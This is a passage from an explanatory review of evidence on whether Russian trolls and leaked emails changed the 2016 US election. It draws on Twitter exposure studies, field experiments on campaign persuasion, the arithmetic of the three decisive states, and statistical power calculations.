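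The typical respondent had about ten Russian posts in their feed over the whole campaign. The heaviest recipients had well over a hundred a day and are unlikely to have read them all. In the last month, the average respondent's feed contained 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from American politicians.

Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. Few of these people followed a Russian account. Most of the posts reached them through retweets by ordinary users they followed.

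The researchers then tested whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views more between April and the election. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes the influence of fixed characteristics such as education or upbringing. The survey covered political ideology and eight issues, including a border wall and tariffs on China, and asked where people thought each candidate stood. The average relationship with exposure was 0.05 standard deviations for people's own positions and 0.06 for how far apart they thought the candidates were. For 17 of the 18 measures, the researchers could rule out any relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

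To estimate the effect on votes, they compared their model's prediction given the posts people received with its prediction if nobody had received any. The posts were associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote. The 90 percent interval ran from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78, and the upper end is about the size of his winning margin in Wisconsin. Because the agency wanted some people to stay at home, the researchers also tried a broader measure that counted Clinton supporters who abstained or chose a third party. It showed no benefit to Trump either.

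Eady and colleagues stress that these relationships may not be causal, because nobody assigned the posts at random. They could see which posts were in a person's feed but not which ones the person read, and this kind of measurement error usually makes a real relationship look weaker. They relied on Twitter to identify the Russian accounts. They studied only the text of posts on one platform, and not the leaked emails.

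Because the posts were concentrated, the estimates depend mostly on the heaviest recipients, who tended to be strong Republicans with little room to move towards Trump. The same posts might have had more effect on undecided voters. But most of the material on Twitter did not go to undecided voters, so this limitation matters less for judging what happened in 2016.

### Contact with Russian accounts in late 2017

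Bail and colleagues studied a later period. In October and November 2017, they had surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, for another project. Twitter then gave them a list of 4,256 accounts belonging to the agency, so they could see which respondents had come into contact with one. Contact included likes, retweets and follows, as well as cases where someone a respondent followed had mentioned one of the accounts.

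About 19 percent of the sample had some contact on record. Most of it came before the first survey or after the second, so the main analysis compares just 44 people whose first contact fell between the two with 1,106 people who had none. The researchers looked at six outcomes:

- how warmly people felt towards the other party
- whether they would mind having its members as relatives, friends or colleagues
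- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their answers to ten questions on political issues
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts leaned towards their own party

None changed significantly. With only 44 people in contact with the accounts, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

To get a larger sample, the researchers used older YouGov surveys in which the same people had placed themselves on a five-point ideological scale at various times between February 2016 and April 2018. These covered 213 people with at least one contact, 110 with at least two and 67 with at least three. If the accounts polarised people, more contact should have pushed them further from the centre. The researchers found no significant movement, and the estimates pointed slightly towards the centre. But few people change their place on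 a five-point scale, so the test would miss smaller shifts of opinion.

The people most likely to interact with the agency's accounts mostly followed accounts on their own political side, took a strong interest in politics and used Twitter often. Bail and colleagues suggest that the trolls mostly reached people who were already polarised. Unlike Eady and colleagues, they found no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats. This may be because most of the Russian posts in Eady's data arrived through other people's retweets, and Bail's team could not count those retweets because Twitter had deleted them.

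Their study provides little evidence about the election. It did not measure votes and left out independents. Twitter had suspended many of the agency's accounts in early 2017, which cut the number active on a typical day from about 300 to 100. In PsyPost's *Study finds no evidence Russian troll campaign impacted polarization*, Bail said that the results "cannot speak to the influence of trolls in the 2016 election", and that his team had not examined public trust or the news cycle. Citing the paper as proof that the trolls achieved nothing in 2016 is therefore threat deflation.

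### Trolls, polls and betting odds

Some researchers have found signs of an effect. *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (Ruck, 2019) compared 2016 opinion polls with the number of retweets and likes the agency's tweets received. Changes in one candidate's poll numbers consistently followed changes in retweets, and the relationship was strongest at a gap of one week.

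News events could produce the same pattern. The agency's accounts reacted quickly to news, such as Clinton's stumble as she left a ceremony on 11 September. An event like that could set off a burst of retweets within hours and lower her poll numbers the next week, even if no voter had read a Russian tweet. The analysis also singles out one candidate and the best-fitting interval, which makes a chance result more likely.

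Almond and colleagues used Russian public holidays to separate the trolls' effect from that of news events. The agency's English-language tweets fell by 35 percent on those holidays, and there is no obvious reason for American politics to follow the Russian calendar. On PredictIt, a market where Americans bet on elections, the Democrats' implied chance of winning rose by about one percentage point on Russian holidays, and the Republicans' fell by about as much. If the effect is proportional to the number of tweets, removing the trolls altogether would have moved the odds by about three points.

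The result is based on only fifteen holidays. The researchers had to drop 4 November 2016 because the market closed soon afterwards, so the last holiday they used was Russia Day, on 12 June. Their data therefore end before the party conventions, before WikiLeaks published any of the stolen emails, and before the final month of the campaign, when the agency was most active.

Betting odds are also a poor substitute for votes. They reflect what traders think will happen, and a one-point change in the chance of winning could reflect a far smaller change in expected vote share. The timing is odd too, because voters whom the trolls had won over in earlier weeks would not abandon Trump for one day just because the trolls were on holiday. Traders reacting to the mood of their Twitter feeds might behave like that. Almond and colleagues found no effect on the odds for the 2020 election, but those data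 cover only eight holidays, all years before the vote.

*Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues, 2020) also reports a change over time. People tweeted at a different rate and in a different tone after one of the agency's accounts had contacted them. However, the agency chose whom to contact, and people's habits change anyway, so Dutta and colleagues do not claim that the contact caused these changes.

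The agency's posts probably changed few votes. On Twitter, a small number of people, who tended to support Trump already, received most of the posts, and users saw far more from American news outlets and politicians. The people who received the posts did not move towards Trump. These findings fit the small effects that researchers usually find when they test ordinary campaign messages.

Conclusions about Facebook and Instagram are less certain, because nobody has linked what people saw there to how they voted. The agency may also have reached a quite different audience there than on Twitter. Jamieson counted 28 of the agency's Facebook advertisements that appeared more than 10,000 times in November 2016, 27 of them aimed at Black users. Neither Twitter study would have detected an effect on turnout among people who saw these advertisements.

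Eady and colleagues suggest that the operation's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, and so give them a reason to distrust elections. They did not test this hypothesis.

### From stolen emails to votes

Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, has made the best-known case that Russia changed the result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2018), which she directs, summarised the conclusion of her book *Cyberwar* as "although not certain, it is likely" that the Russians helped elect Trump. Her argument has three steps, each with weaker evidence than the one before: the leaks made news coverage less favourable to Clinton, the coverage and the debates lowered voters' opinion of her, and this cost her votes in an election decided by 78,000 votes in three states.

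The leaks clearly affected the news. Debbie Wasserman Schultz resigned as head of the Democratic National Committee in July because of what the first emails revealed. Jamieson emphasizes the afternoon of 7 October most. At 3 p.m. the US government announced that Russia was behind the hacking. At about 4:05 *The Washington Post* published the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which Trump boasted about grabbing women. WikiLeaks released the first of Podesta's emails at 4:32.

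Jamieson argues that the emails drew attention away from both other stories. By her timeline, however, the tape had already displaced the government's announcement before the emails appeared. In the lecture *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited US Media in 2016*, Jamieson (2018) said that the announcement would have dominated that Sunday's political programmes if there had been no tape. So the announcement probably would have received little attention that weekend even without the leak.

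The emails gave journalists a damaging story about Clinton to run alongside the tape. Google searches for "WikiLeaks" and "Access Hollywood" over the following month suggest that public interest in the emails also lasted longer than interest in the tape. Coverage of Clinton began to grow more negative after 7 October, before James Comey, the director of the FBI, disclosed on 28 October that he had reopened an investigation into her emails. Weekly averages of tone cannot separate the effect of the leaks from that of other news. But the major newspapers all ran several stories that they could not have written without the stolen emails.

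Moderators also drew on the leaks for questions in the last two presidential debates. In the second debate, a moderator asked Clinton about a leaked passage on holding one position in public and another in private. In the third debate, the moderator quoted her telling a Brazilian bank that she dreamed of "open trade and open borders", but left out the end of the sentence, which was about green energy. Clinton replied that she had been talking about energy, which Jamieson thinks sounded like an excuse to viewers who had never heard the full sentence. How much these questions hurt Clinton depends partly on what the moderators would have asked instead, which nobody knows.

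The evidence that the debates changed opinions is mixed. Crooks and Liars' *Expert* (2018) quotes an interview in which Jamieson said that viewers of these two debates differed from non-viewers on whether Clinton says one thing and does another. But people who chose to watch may already have held different views.

In *Learning From the 2016 U.S. General Election Presidential Debates*, Jamieson and Ken Winneg followed the same people over time and found that watching the first and third debates had little effect on views of either candidate's qualifications, or on whether people thought the candidates would threaten the nation's well-being. The third debate included the question about open borders. The study makes a large effect harder to believe, but it does not refute the argument, because it did not cover the second debate and voters could think Clinton qualified but dishonest.

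The link to votes is weaker still. As many as one in eight likely voters were undecided as the election approached, and those who decided late in the closest states broke decisively for Trump. But Comey's letter dominated the news in the last eleven days. Jamieson said in the lecture that no apparently new hacked material came out in that period, and that her evidence for it was her weakest. She suggested that Russian disinformation may have influenced Comey's decisions, which would give Russia an indirect role, but this is speculation about his motives. She also acknowledged that opinion moving in the direction Russia wanted does not show that Russia moved it, and called that causal link "highly problematic".

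Some critics think the whole campaign mattered too little for the leaks to have been important. *Cyberwar*, in the New York Journal of Books, describes their view that fundamentals such as the state of the economy largely settled the popular vote, and that everything that happened in the campaign moved it by only about a third of a percentage point. However, that figure is a net total. If the Access Hollywood tape cost Trump two points and the leaks cost Clinton two, the total would be zero despite the leaks' large effect. Forecasts based on the fundamentals are also often wrong by more than a third of a point, so comparing a forecast with the result cannot isolate an effect that small.

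The leaks therefore changed the campaign, and they could have changed enough votes to matter, but Jamieson's evidence for the final steps is too weak to support her word "likely". A claim that the leaks had no effect would be just as hard to defend. Neither of the Twitter studies examined the leaks, and a study that did would be hard to design. Every major news outlet ran stories about the emails for a month, so few voters can have missed them entirely, and those few would differ from other voters in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

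## How much do ordinary political campaigns change votes?

In American general elections, a leaflet, phone call or doorstep visit shortly before polling day changes very few votes. The best estimate from field experiments is one vote for every 800 people contacted. Campaigns have more success in ballot measures, where voters decide a question directly, in contests between little-known candidates, and in getting people to vote. These studies are a useful guide to how much a political message is likely to change votes because most of them assigned messages at random, which nobody could do with the Russian posts of 2016.

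### The minimal-effects idea

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues at Columbia University reached an early version of this conclusion in the 1940s. They interviewed the same voters in Erie County, Ohio, repeatedly during the 1940 presidential campaign, and did a similar study in Elmira, New York, in 1948. The campaigns mostly strengthened people's existing preferences and converted few voters. Researchers came to call this finding "minimal effects".

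Psychologists running laboratory experiments, meanwhile, kept finding that a single message could change many people's minds. Hovland (1959), in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, explained how the experimental and survey results could both be correct. An experimenter makes sure everyone receives the message. Outside the laboratory, people choose what to read and watch, so a party's message goes largely to its own supporters. Experimenters also tended to measure opinions soon after the message, before the effect could fade, and to pick topics that people had no strong feelings about. Much of this still applies to survey experiments.

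By the early 2000s, many reviews of the research treated the view that campaigns have minimal effects as refuted. One common objection to it was that campaigns have large effects that cancel out because each side answers the other's advertising. Field experiments can test this because an opposing campaign does not know which voters are in the control group, so it cannot direct its answers only at the voters who received the message.

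### Forty-nine field experiments

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies. In all of them, real campaigns chose whom to contact and what to say. The earlier experiments provided 29 estimates of the effect of contact by mail, phone, doorstep visit, television or online advertisement in the last two months of a general election. On average, contact raised support for the campaign's candidate by 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.29 to 0.55. The top of that range is about one extra vote for every 180 people contacted.

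This average depends heavily on one experiment with campaign mail, which found almost exactly no effect and had a far narrower interval than the others. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives that experiment about 70 percent of the total weight. Without it, the average would be about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. That is still small, but the other 28 estimates support an average of zero less firmly than all 29 do.

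The earlier evidence was weakest on conversations, which many researchers expected to be the most persuasive kind of contact. Kalla and Broockman therefore partnered with Working America, an affiliate of the AFL-CIO, the largest US trade union federation. Working America first recruited voters by mail for online surveys on a wide range of subjects. Its canvassers later visited these voters and gave a random half an argument for a candidate and the rest an unrelated message. The researchers then used follow-up surveys to compare only people who had opened the door, so everyone in the treatment group had received the argument.

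Four of these experiments, in Ohio, North Carolina, Florida and Missouri, measured opinions in the last two months of the 2016 campaign. The average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, or about −0.25 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −2.2 to 1.7. Adding the earlier experiments with personal contact and two nonrandomized studies of visits gave an average of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

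Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation, because the same organisation raised its candidate's support by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary and raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two points in 2016. Voters had not already heard too many such arguments either, since the great majority had received no other visit meant to persuade them.

### Early persuasion and how it fades

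Campaign contact looked more effective when it came more than two months before a general election and researchers measured it at once. The average was 2.1 points, although the interval just included zero. In four cases researchers also measured the same voters again nearer the election, and in three of those they tested the same kind of message late in the campaign. Kalla and Broockman report these effects, in percentage points:

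| Contact | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative elections | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate seat | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

All four early effects are statistically significant, and none of the later ones are. The television advertisements from Rick Perry's campaign for governor lost their effect within a week. Because effects decay, an influence operation that starts a year before an election may have no effect left by polling day.

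The table probably exaggerates the decay somewhat. These studies include most of the field experiments that found any persuasion in a general election, and chance has often inflated first estimates that stand out as large. A second measurement would tend to be smaller even if nobody had changed their mind back. The later estimates are also imprecise, with margins of error of three to seven points. Changes in opinion may also last longer for issues than for candidates. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues on college fees for undocumented immigrants, more than a third of the effect remained after five weeks.

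### Exceptions close to election day

Persuasion did seem to work near election day when a candidate had taken an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had worked hard to find voters who would care. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find supporters of its cause, many of whom did not know that the Republican senator disagreed with them. It then mailed them his record. The mailing corrected many people's beliefs and moved the vote among recipients 3.9 points toward his opponent. The group could target only people who had answered its survey, and most voters do not answer such surveys.

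In a 2016 experiment in North Carolina, Working America left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which public toilets transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to respond well and white voters badly, which the organisation had not predicted, so it took many white voters off its list. It also adjusted its list in Ohio, where later visits appeared to add 2.75 points to Hillary Clinton's support.

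In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a summary for practitioners, Kalla and Broockman estimate that using early experiments to choose targets gained 5.6 additional votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential contest, and 9.3 in another state's Senate race. Both estimates are far above the average effect of zero, but they come from comparisons without random assignment, and Kalla and Broockman warn in the longer paper that the exceptions to that average could be statistical flukes. More important for influence operations, Working America needed voter lists, repeated surveys and doorstep canvassers to find its persuadable voters, and a foreign operator would struggle to get all three.

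### Loyal voters or well-informed ones?

Kalla and Broockman explain their results mainly by party labels and competing messages. Most Americans now agree with their party on the issues they care about, so learning more about a candidate's positions rarely gives them a reason to vote for the other party. By the last weeks of a campaign, they have also heard both sides in the news and kept the information they wanted. An advertisement meant to make one issue seem more important then has little effect, because voters can already decide using the party label on the ballot.

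Results from contests without party labels fit this explanation. Across studies of ballot measures, campaign contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. The evidence from primaries is weaker than their higher average of 4.5 points suggests. The interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, and individual estimates range from under half a point to 42 points, though Kalla and Broockman describe the effects as clear.

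The North Carolina experiment offers a more direct comparison. Canvassers also left material about a state Supreme Court election without party labels, and support for their candidate rose by about nine points, compared with a statistically insignificant rise of about 3.5 points in the governor's race. But voters know little about judges, so the difference could reflect a lack of information as well as the absence of a label.

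Information alone could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose that a voter's opinion of a candidate is the average of everything they have heard so far. After *W* earlier pieces of information, one more message changes that opinion by

change = (message − existing opinion) / (*W* + 1)

If the voter has heard four things about the candidate, the next message moves their opinion a fifth of the way towards it, but if they have heard 99, it moves their opinion only a hundredth of the way. Late messages about famous candidates can therefore fail even when voters have no party loyalty.

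*When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) reports four survey experiments conducted during the 2020 presidential election, in which 113,742 people received some of 291 messages about Donald Trump or Joe Biden. The results supported the prediction that voters respond more to messages about the candidate they know less well, as they should if information matters. Blind loyalty should instead make them resist messages about either candidate. Loyalty may still matter, but the results suggest that even committed partisans will respond to something they have not heard before.

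### Experiments with advertisements

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested whether some kinds of advertisement are more persuasive than others, and whether some kinds of voter are easier to persuade. They ran a survey experiment 59 times throughout the 2016 campaign, testing 49 presidential advertisements on 34,000 people. The average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and had no statistically significant effect on voting intentions. Effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and positive messages, and in primaries and the general election.

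Campaigns also run such tests themselves. In 2018 and 2020, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning organisations paid the technology company Swayable to test their advertisements in survey experiments. Swayable's complete archive covers 617 advertisements, including those that failed. Voting intentions were measured immediately after viewing. The average advertisement moved them by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, and by 1.2 points in 2020 and 2.3 points in 2018 in elections for lower offices.

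Some advertisements were 50% more persuasive than average, but no theory reliably predicted which ones. Features that seemed to help in 2018 did not help in 2020. Testing advertisements is therefore very valuable to a campaign with a large budget, and simulations based on the archive suggest spending more than a tenth of the media budget on it.

These averages are higher than those from field experiments, much as Hovland would have expected. *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2020) argues that tests of single messages probably overstate their effect, because they remove the message from "the chaotic din of real-world politics". It also objects that some tests take place before voters' party loyalties are fully engaged.

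Critics worry that field experiments can also understate the effects of advertising, because they test too little of it. *The impact of digital advertising on turnout* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2022) quotes a pollster who compared testing one advertisement with feeding people a single potato chip and then checking their health. The paper's experiment tested many more advertisements per person. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million on social media advertising against Trump over eight months in 2020. It targeted about two million moderate voters with little political information in five closely contested states, and withheld the advertisements from a random group of them. The others received an average of 754 each.

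Overall turnout fell by 0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Voters who leaned towards Biden became 0.4 points more likely to vote and those who leaned towards Trump became 0.3 points less likely, a difference that was just statistically significant. The Biden leaners had an estimated 30 to 40 percent chance of supporting Trump, and the Trump leaners had a 60 to 70 percent chance. If those estimates were accurate, about a third of each group preferred the other candidate, so the changes in turnout gained Biden only about 1,100 votes across all five states. The advertisements may also have changed whom people voted for, but Aggarwal and colleagues could not measure this because they could see only who voted.

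Two further experiments from 2020 were part of a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited people who used one of the platforms for more than 15 minutes a day. They paid a randomly chosen 27 percent $150 to stay off that platform for the six weeks before the election, and paid the others $25 to stay off it for one week.

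Leaving Facebook reduced Trump's lead over Biden among these users by 2.6 points, equivalent to 13 in every 1,000 switching from Trump to Biden. After adjusting for the number of outcomes tested, the result narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Opinions of Trump did not change significantly, which makes a real effect on votes less likely. Turnout did not change significantly either. But treating these results as proof that Facebook had no effect on votes would understate the threat. The experiment also provides little evidence about any particular message, because people who left lost news, friends' posts and advertisements all at once.

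Zengin's *Stop Blaming Social Media for Everything* reports a smaller trial of the same kind from the 2024 election, with 4,971 people and a two-week break from Facebook. That trial also found little sign of large effects.

In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), the same team left people on the platforms and removed only political advertisements from their feeds, again for six weeks. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week. Of the presidential advertisements, 46 percent asked for donations and only 26 percent tried to persuade. Parties showed their advertisements mostly to their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer than people who had already decided.

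Removing the advertisements made no significant difference to any main outcome. The researchers could rule out an effect on opinions of Trump larger than 0.024 standard deviations, but their estimates for votes were less precise. Among users of both parties, seeing the advertisements increased the lead of their own party's candidate by an estimated 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. At the top of that range, $1,000 of advertising would have gained 30 votes, so campaigns could have been getting good value even though the effect was too small to detect. Since both parties were advertising, much of any gain would have cancelled out.

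The table below compares the main experiments. Effects are in percentage points unless another unit is given, with 95 percent intervals in brackets where available.

| Study | Sample | Treatment | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla and Broockman, earlier experiments | 29 estimates | Campaign contact in the last two months | Vote choice | 0.13 (−0.29 to 0.55) |
| Kalla and Broockman, own experiments | Voters in four states | Doorstep conversation | Candidate support | −0.25 (−2.2 to 1.7) |
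| Coppock, Hill and Vavreck | 34,000 people | Presidential advertisements | Candidate rating, five-point scale | About 0.05 scale points |
| Broockman and Kalla | 113,742 people | 291 messages about Trump or Biden | Candidate support | Larger for the less familiar candidate |
| Swayable archive | 617 advertisements | Viewing a campaign advertisement | Voting intention | 0.8 (president, 2020) to 2.3 (lower offices, 2018) |
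| Aggarwal and colleagues | 2 million voters | Eight months of advertising | Turnout | −0.06 (−0.30 to 0.17) |
| Allcott and colleagues, deactivation | 19,857 Facebook users | Staying off Facebook | Trump's lead over Biden | −2.6 (−4.6 to −0.5) |
| Allcott and colleagues, deactivation | 15,585 Instagram users | Staying off Instagram | Trump's lead over Biden | Not significant (−1.2 to 3.4) |
| Allcott and colleagues, advertising | 36,906 Facebook users | Seeing political advertisements, compared with none | Lead of own party's candidate | 2.0 (−0.2 to 4.2) |

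### Television and partisan news

The case that campaigns have more than minimal effects is strongest for television advertising, where Kalla and Broockman found few experiments. Gordon and Hartmann (2013) compared advertising with county results in the presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. They estimated that without any advertising, three states would have voted for the other party in 2000. That election was extremely close, so even small effects could have changed who won those states.

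The New Republic describes a study by the political scientists Lynn Vavreck and John Sides and a co-author that covered television advertising in more than 4,500 elections from 2000 to 2018. Among other methods, the study compared neighbouring counties in the same state that received different amounts of advertising because they belonged to different television markets. One additional broadcast had two to four times as much effect in elections for governor and Congress as in presidential elections, and 10 to 19 times as much in elections for lesser state offices such as attorney general. Vavreck told the magazine that the effects are small and soon disappear, but that "small does not mean inconsequential, especially in a close race".

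The researchers also reported in Newsday that adding more advertisements only slightly reduced the effect of each one. A campaign that can afford thousands more broadcasts than its opponent can therefore build up a real advantage. But the advertising was not assigned at random, and campaigns may buy more where their private polls are already improving. Comparing neighbouring counties reduces this problem but does not remove it.

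These findings can be reconciled with the field experiments. Most of those experiments measured the effect of one extra contact, and an effect too small for them to detect could add up over thousands of broadcasts. Spenkuch and Toniatti, whose estimate Allcott and colleagues cite, estimate that a campaign gains one vote for every $170 it spends on television, or about six votes per $1,000. The Facebook results are compatible with that figure. The disagreement is mostly about whether to call a small effect "zero", which matters more to a campaign that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars than to an operation that spends thousands.

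Partisan news channels may have larger effects because people watch them for years. DellaVigna and Kaplan studied the spread of Fox News, a conservative channel, which reached some American towns before others because of differences between local cable companies. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican presidential vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that received the channel. In a later experiment that Allcott and colleagues mention, regular Fox viewers paid to watch its rival CNN for a month came to trust Fox less. Both findings suggest that a steady supply of different information can move committed partisans, but a covert operator rarely gets that much of anyone's attention.

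### Turnout

Changing whether people vote is often easier than changing how they vote. Before a 2006 primary in Michigan, Gerber, Green and Larimer sent some households a letter listing which of their neighbours had voted in earlier elections, and promised an updated list afterwards. Turnout rose by about eight percentage points. Few interventions raise turnout that much, and the letter worked by threatening embarrassment, not by making a political argument.

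Online messages have much smaller effects on each person but can reach far more people. In the 2010 trial with 61 million Facebook users, the messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, roughly one in a thousand recipients, according to *Social influence and political mobilization*. Another 280,000 voted because the messages had affected their friends, though only close friends they often interacted with made a difference. A fake account would have trouble having that influence, since its contacts are mostly strangers.

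An operation may try to lower turnout instead, as the Internet Research Agency tried to do among Black Americans. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) argues that averages across a whole population can hide such effects on the groups that advertisers target. The Acronym trial provides some support, because its average effect of almost zero concealed small movements in opposite directions. It found no significant effect on Black voters, but its advertisements were not designed to discourage them from voting, so the trial does not rule out an effect from messages that are.

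Turning out a supporter who would otherwise have stayed at home also changes the gap between two candidates by only one vote, whereas persuading someone to switch from one to the other changes it by two.

### From American campaigns to covert operations and other countries

These results apply best to an influence operation's posts and advertisements. The typical Twitter user in the study by Eady and colleagues had about ten Russian posts in their feed over eight months. Acronym delivered 754 advertisements to each person in the same length of time and changed turnout very little. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook advertising could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to decide the 2016 election. Their argument is strong for the paid advertisements but weaker for the agency's 80,000 unpaid posts, which reached many more people.

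None of the experiments above measured how much more persuasive an operation is when it hides its source. But the advantage would have to be very large to matter much on its own, because even three times the average effect of late campaign contact would be only about 0.4 points.

Kalla and Broockman explicitly leave out the effects of what candidates do and what the news media report, so their findings do not cover leaks like the stolen Democratic emails, which reached voters mainly through the news. If voters respond to new information, a damaging leak should have more effect than another advertisement. But Hillary Clinton had been famous for decades, so most voters already had a lot of information to weigh a leak against. The experiments cannot show which consideration mattered more in 2016.

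These studies also do not show whether an influence operation can make people distrust elections. Removing political advertisements in 2020 had no detectable effect on whether people thought the election was legitimate, but most of those advertisements asked for money or support, which is a different message from telling people their votes will not count.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. Allcott and colleagues compare several trials by votes gained per 1,000 times an advertisement appeared. Their own American estimates are 0.35 or 0.93, depending on which advertisements count as presidential, and a trial in Berlin's 2016 state election found 0.92. A trial in Mexico's 2018 municipal elections, which used Facebook advertisements about incumbents' performance, found 23, but that estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from about −5 to 51. A larger effect there would still make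 sense, since voters often know little about how their local government has performed.

*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes a trial in which people left Facebook during France's 2022 presidential election. As in the American trials, they knew less about the news afterwards. The comparison with earlier studies covers knowledge, well-being and polarisation, so it gives little evidence on whether French votes are easier to change.

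Where parties are new or voters often switch between them, American primaries and ballot measures may be a better guide than American general elections. If so, direct campaign contact is more likely to have an average effect of two or three points than one near zero. The same may not hold for a national referendum. Many of the American ballot measures concerned subjects like redistricting or teachers' pay, on which people had heard few arguments. By the end of a referendum campaign that has dominated the news for months, most voters have heard both sides many times.

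## Can a finding of no effect rule out a decisive effect?

When an election is very close, a null result seldom rules out a decisive effect, because a shift too small for most studies to detect could have changed the winner. A null result is more useful when the operation reached only a small part of the electorate. For Russia's Twitter posts in 2016, for example, even the largest effect that fits the data was probably too small to change who won.

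### The arithmetic of 2016

Hillary Clinton would have won if she had also carried Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and she needed all three. The table is based on the Federal Election Commission's *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results* (2017). Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the number of switchers needed to reverse a state's result is just over half the margin.

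| State | Votes cast | Trump's margin | Margin as share of votes | Switchers needed | Switchers as share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4,799,284 | 10,704 | 0.22% | 5,353 | 0.11% |
| Wisconsin | 2,976,150 | 22,748 | 0.76% | 11,375 | 0.38% |
| Pennsylvania | 6,165,478 | 44,292 | 0.72% | 22,147 | 0.36% |
| Total | 13,940,912 | 77,744 | 0.56% | 38,875 | 0.28% |

About 0.28 percent of voters could therefore have reversed all three results by switching sides. That is the minimum, because it assumes that each state had only as many switchers as Clinton needed to win it. If the same share of voters had switched in each state, reversing all three results would have taken 0.38 percent, or about 53,000 people, because Wisconsin required that share.

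An operation that worked only through turnout would have had to keep about 77,700 Clinton supporters at home. That is twice the number it would have had to switch to Trump, because a supporter who stayed home would have changed the margin by one vote instead of two.

Moving a Clinton supporter to a third party also changes the margin by one vote. The Internet Research Agency tried to move Clinton supporters to Jill Stein, whose vote total in each of the three states was larger than Trump's margin there. But to change the result through Stein alone, the agency would have had to win her 21 percent of her votes in Michigan, 73 percent in Wisconsin and 89 percent in Pennsylvania. It is very hard to believe that a few social media accounts did that, although a smaller effect of this kind could have combined with others.

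### How small an effect can a study detect?

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually find. By convention, as J-PAL's *Power calculations* explains, "usually" means 80 percent of the time, in a study with a 5 percent chance of reporting an effect when there is none. For a comparison of two randomly assigned groups, the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the formula

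minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × *σ* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups and *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome. The 2.8 is the sum of two numbers. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as statistically significant, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for the estimate to clear the bar four times out of five. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth that results from chance alone.

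When voters split about evenly between two candidates, *σ* is 50 percentage points. With 750 people in each group, the formula gives 2.8 × 50 × √(2/750), or about 7.2 points. The table shows the results for larger studies and each study's chance of detecting the 0.28-point shift calculated above.

| People per group | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Chance of detecting a 0.28-point shift |
|---|---|---|
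| 750 | 7.2 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 2.8 | 6% |
| 40,000 | 1.0 | 12% |
| 500,000 | 0.28 | 80% |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. With 750 people per group, a study would miss even a true effect of 5 points half the time.

Small studies can also make a threat look larger than it is. If the true shift were 0.28 points, a study with 750 people per group would find a significant effect about 5 percent of the time, hardly more often than if there were no effect. Nearly two in five of those significant results would point in the wrong direction, and all of them would be at least 5 points in size, or 18 times the true shift.

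An experiment needs far more survey responses when a message reaches only some of the people it is meant for. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, give the example of a canvassing campaign that moves the people it reaches by 5 points but finds only a fifth of its targets at home. The average difference between the full treatment and control groups is then 1 point, and detecting it takes about 80,000 survey responses, compared with 3,200 if the canvassers could reach everyone.

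### Getting more from the same number of people

Researchers can improve precision by surveying people before the message as well as after it. Most of the variation in political opinion existed before the message, and the earlier answers let researchers subtract much of it. If *ρ* is the correlation between the earlier and later answers, the sample needed for the same precision shrinks to (1 − *ρ*²) times its original size.

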